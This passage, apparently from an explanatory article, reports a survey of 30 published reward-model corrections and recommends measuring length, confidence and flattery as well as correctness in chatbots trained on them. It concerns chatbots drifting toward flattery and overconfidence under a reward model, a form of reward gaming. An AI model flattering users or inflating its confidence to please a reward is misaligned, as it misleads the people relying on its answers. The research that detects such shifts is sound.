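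The researchers surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift. Twelve reported better chatbots after training, which may be enough for a developer who cares only about overall quality. To detect a shift, they recommend applying the corrected reward model to at least two chatbots and measuring changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.
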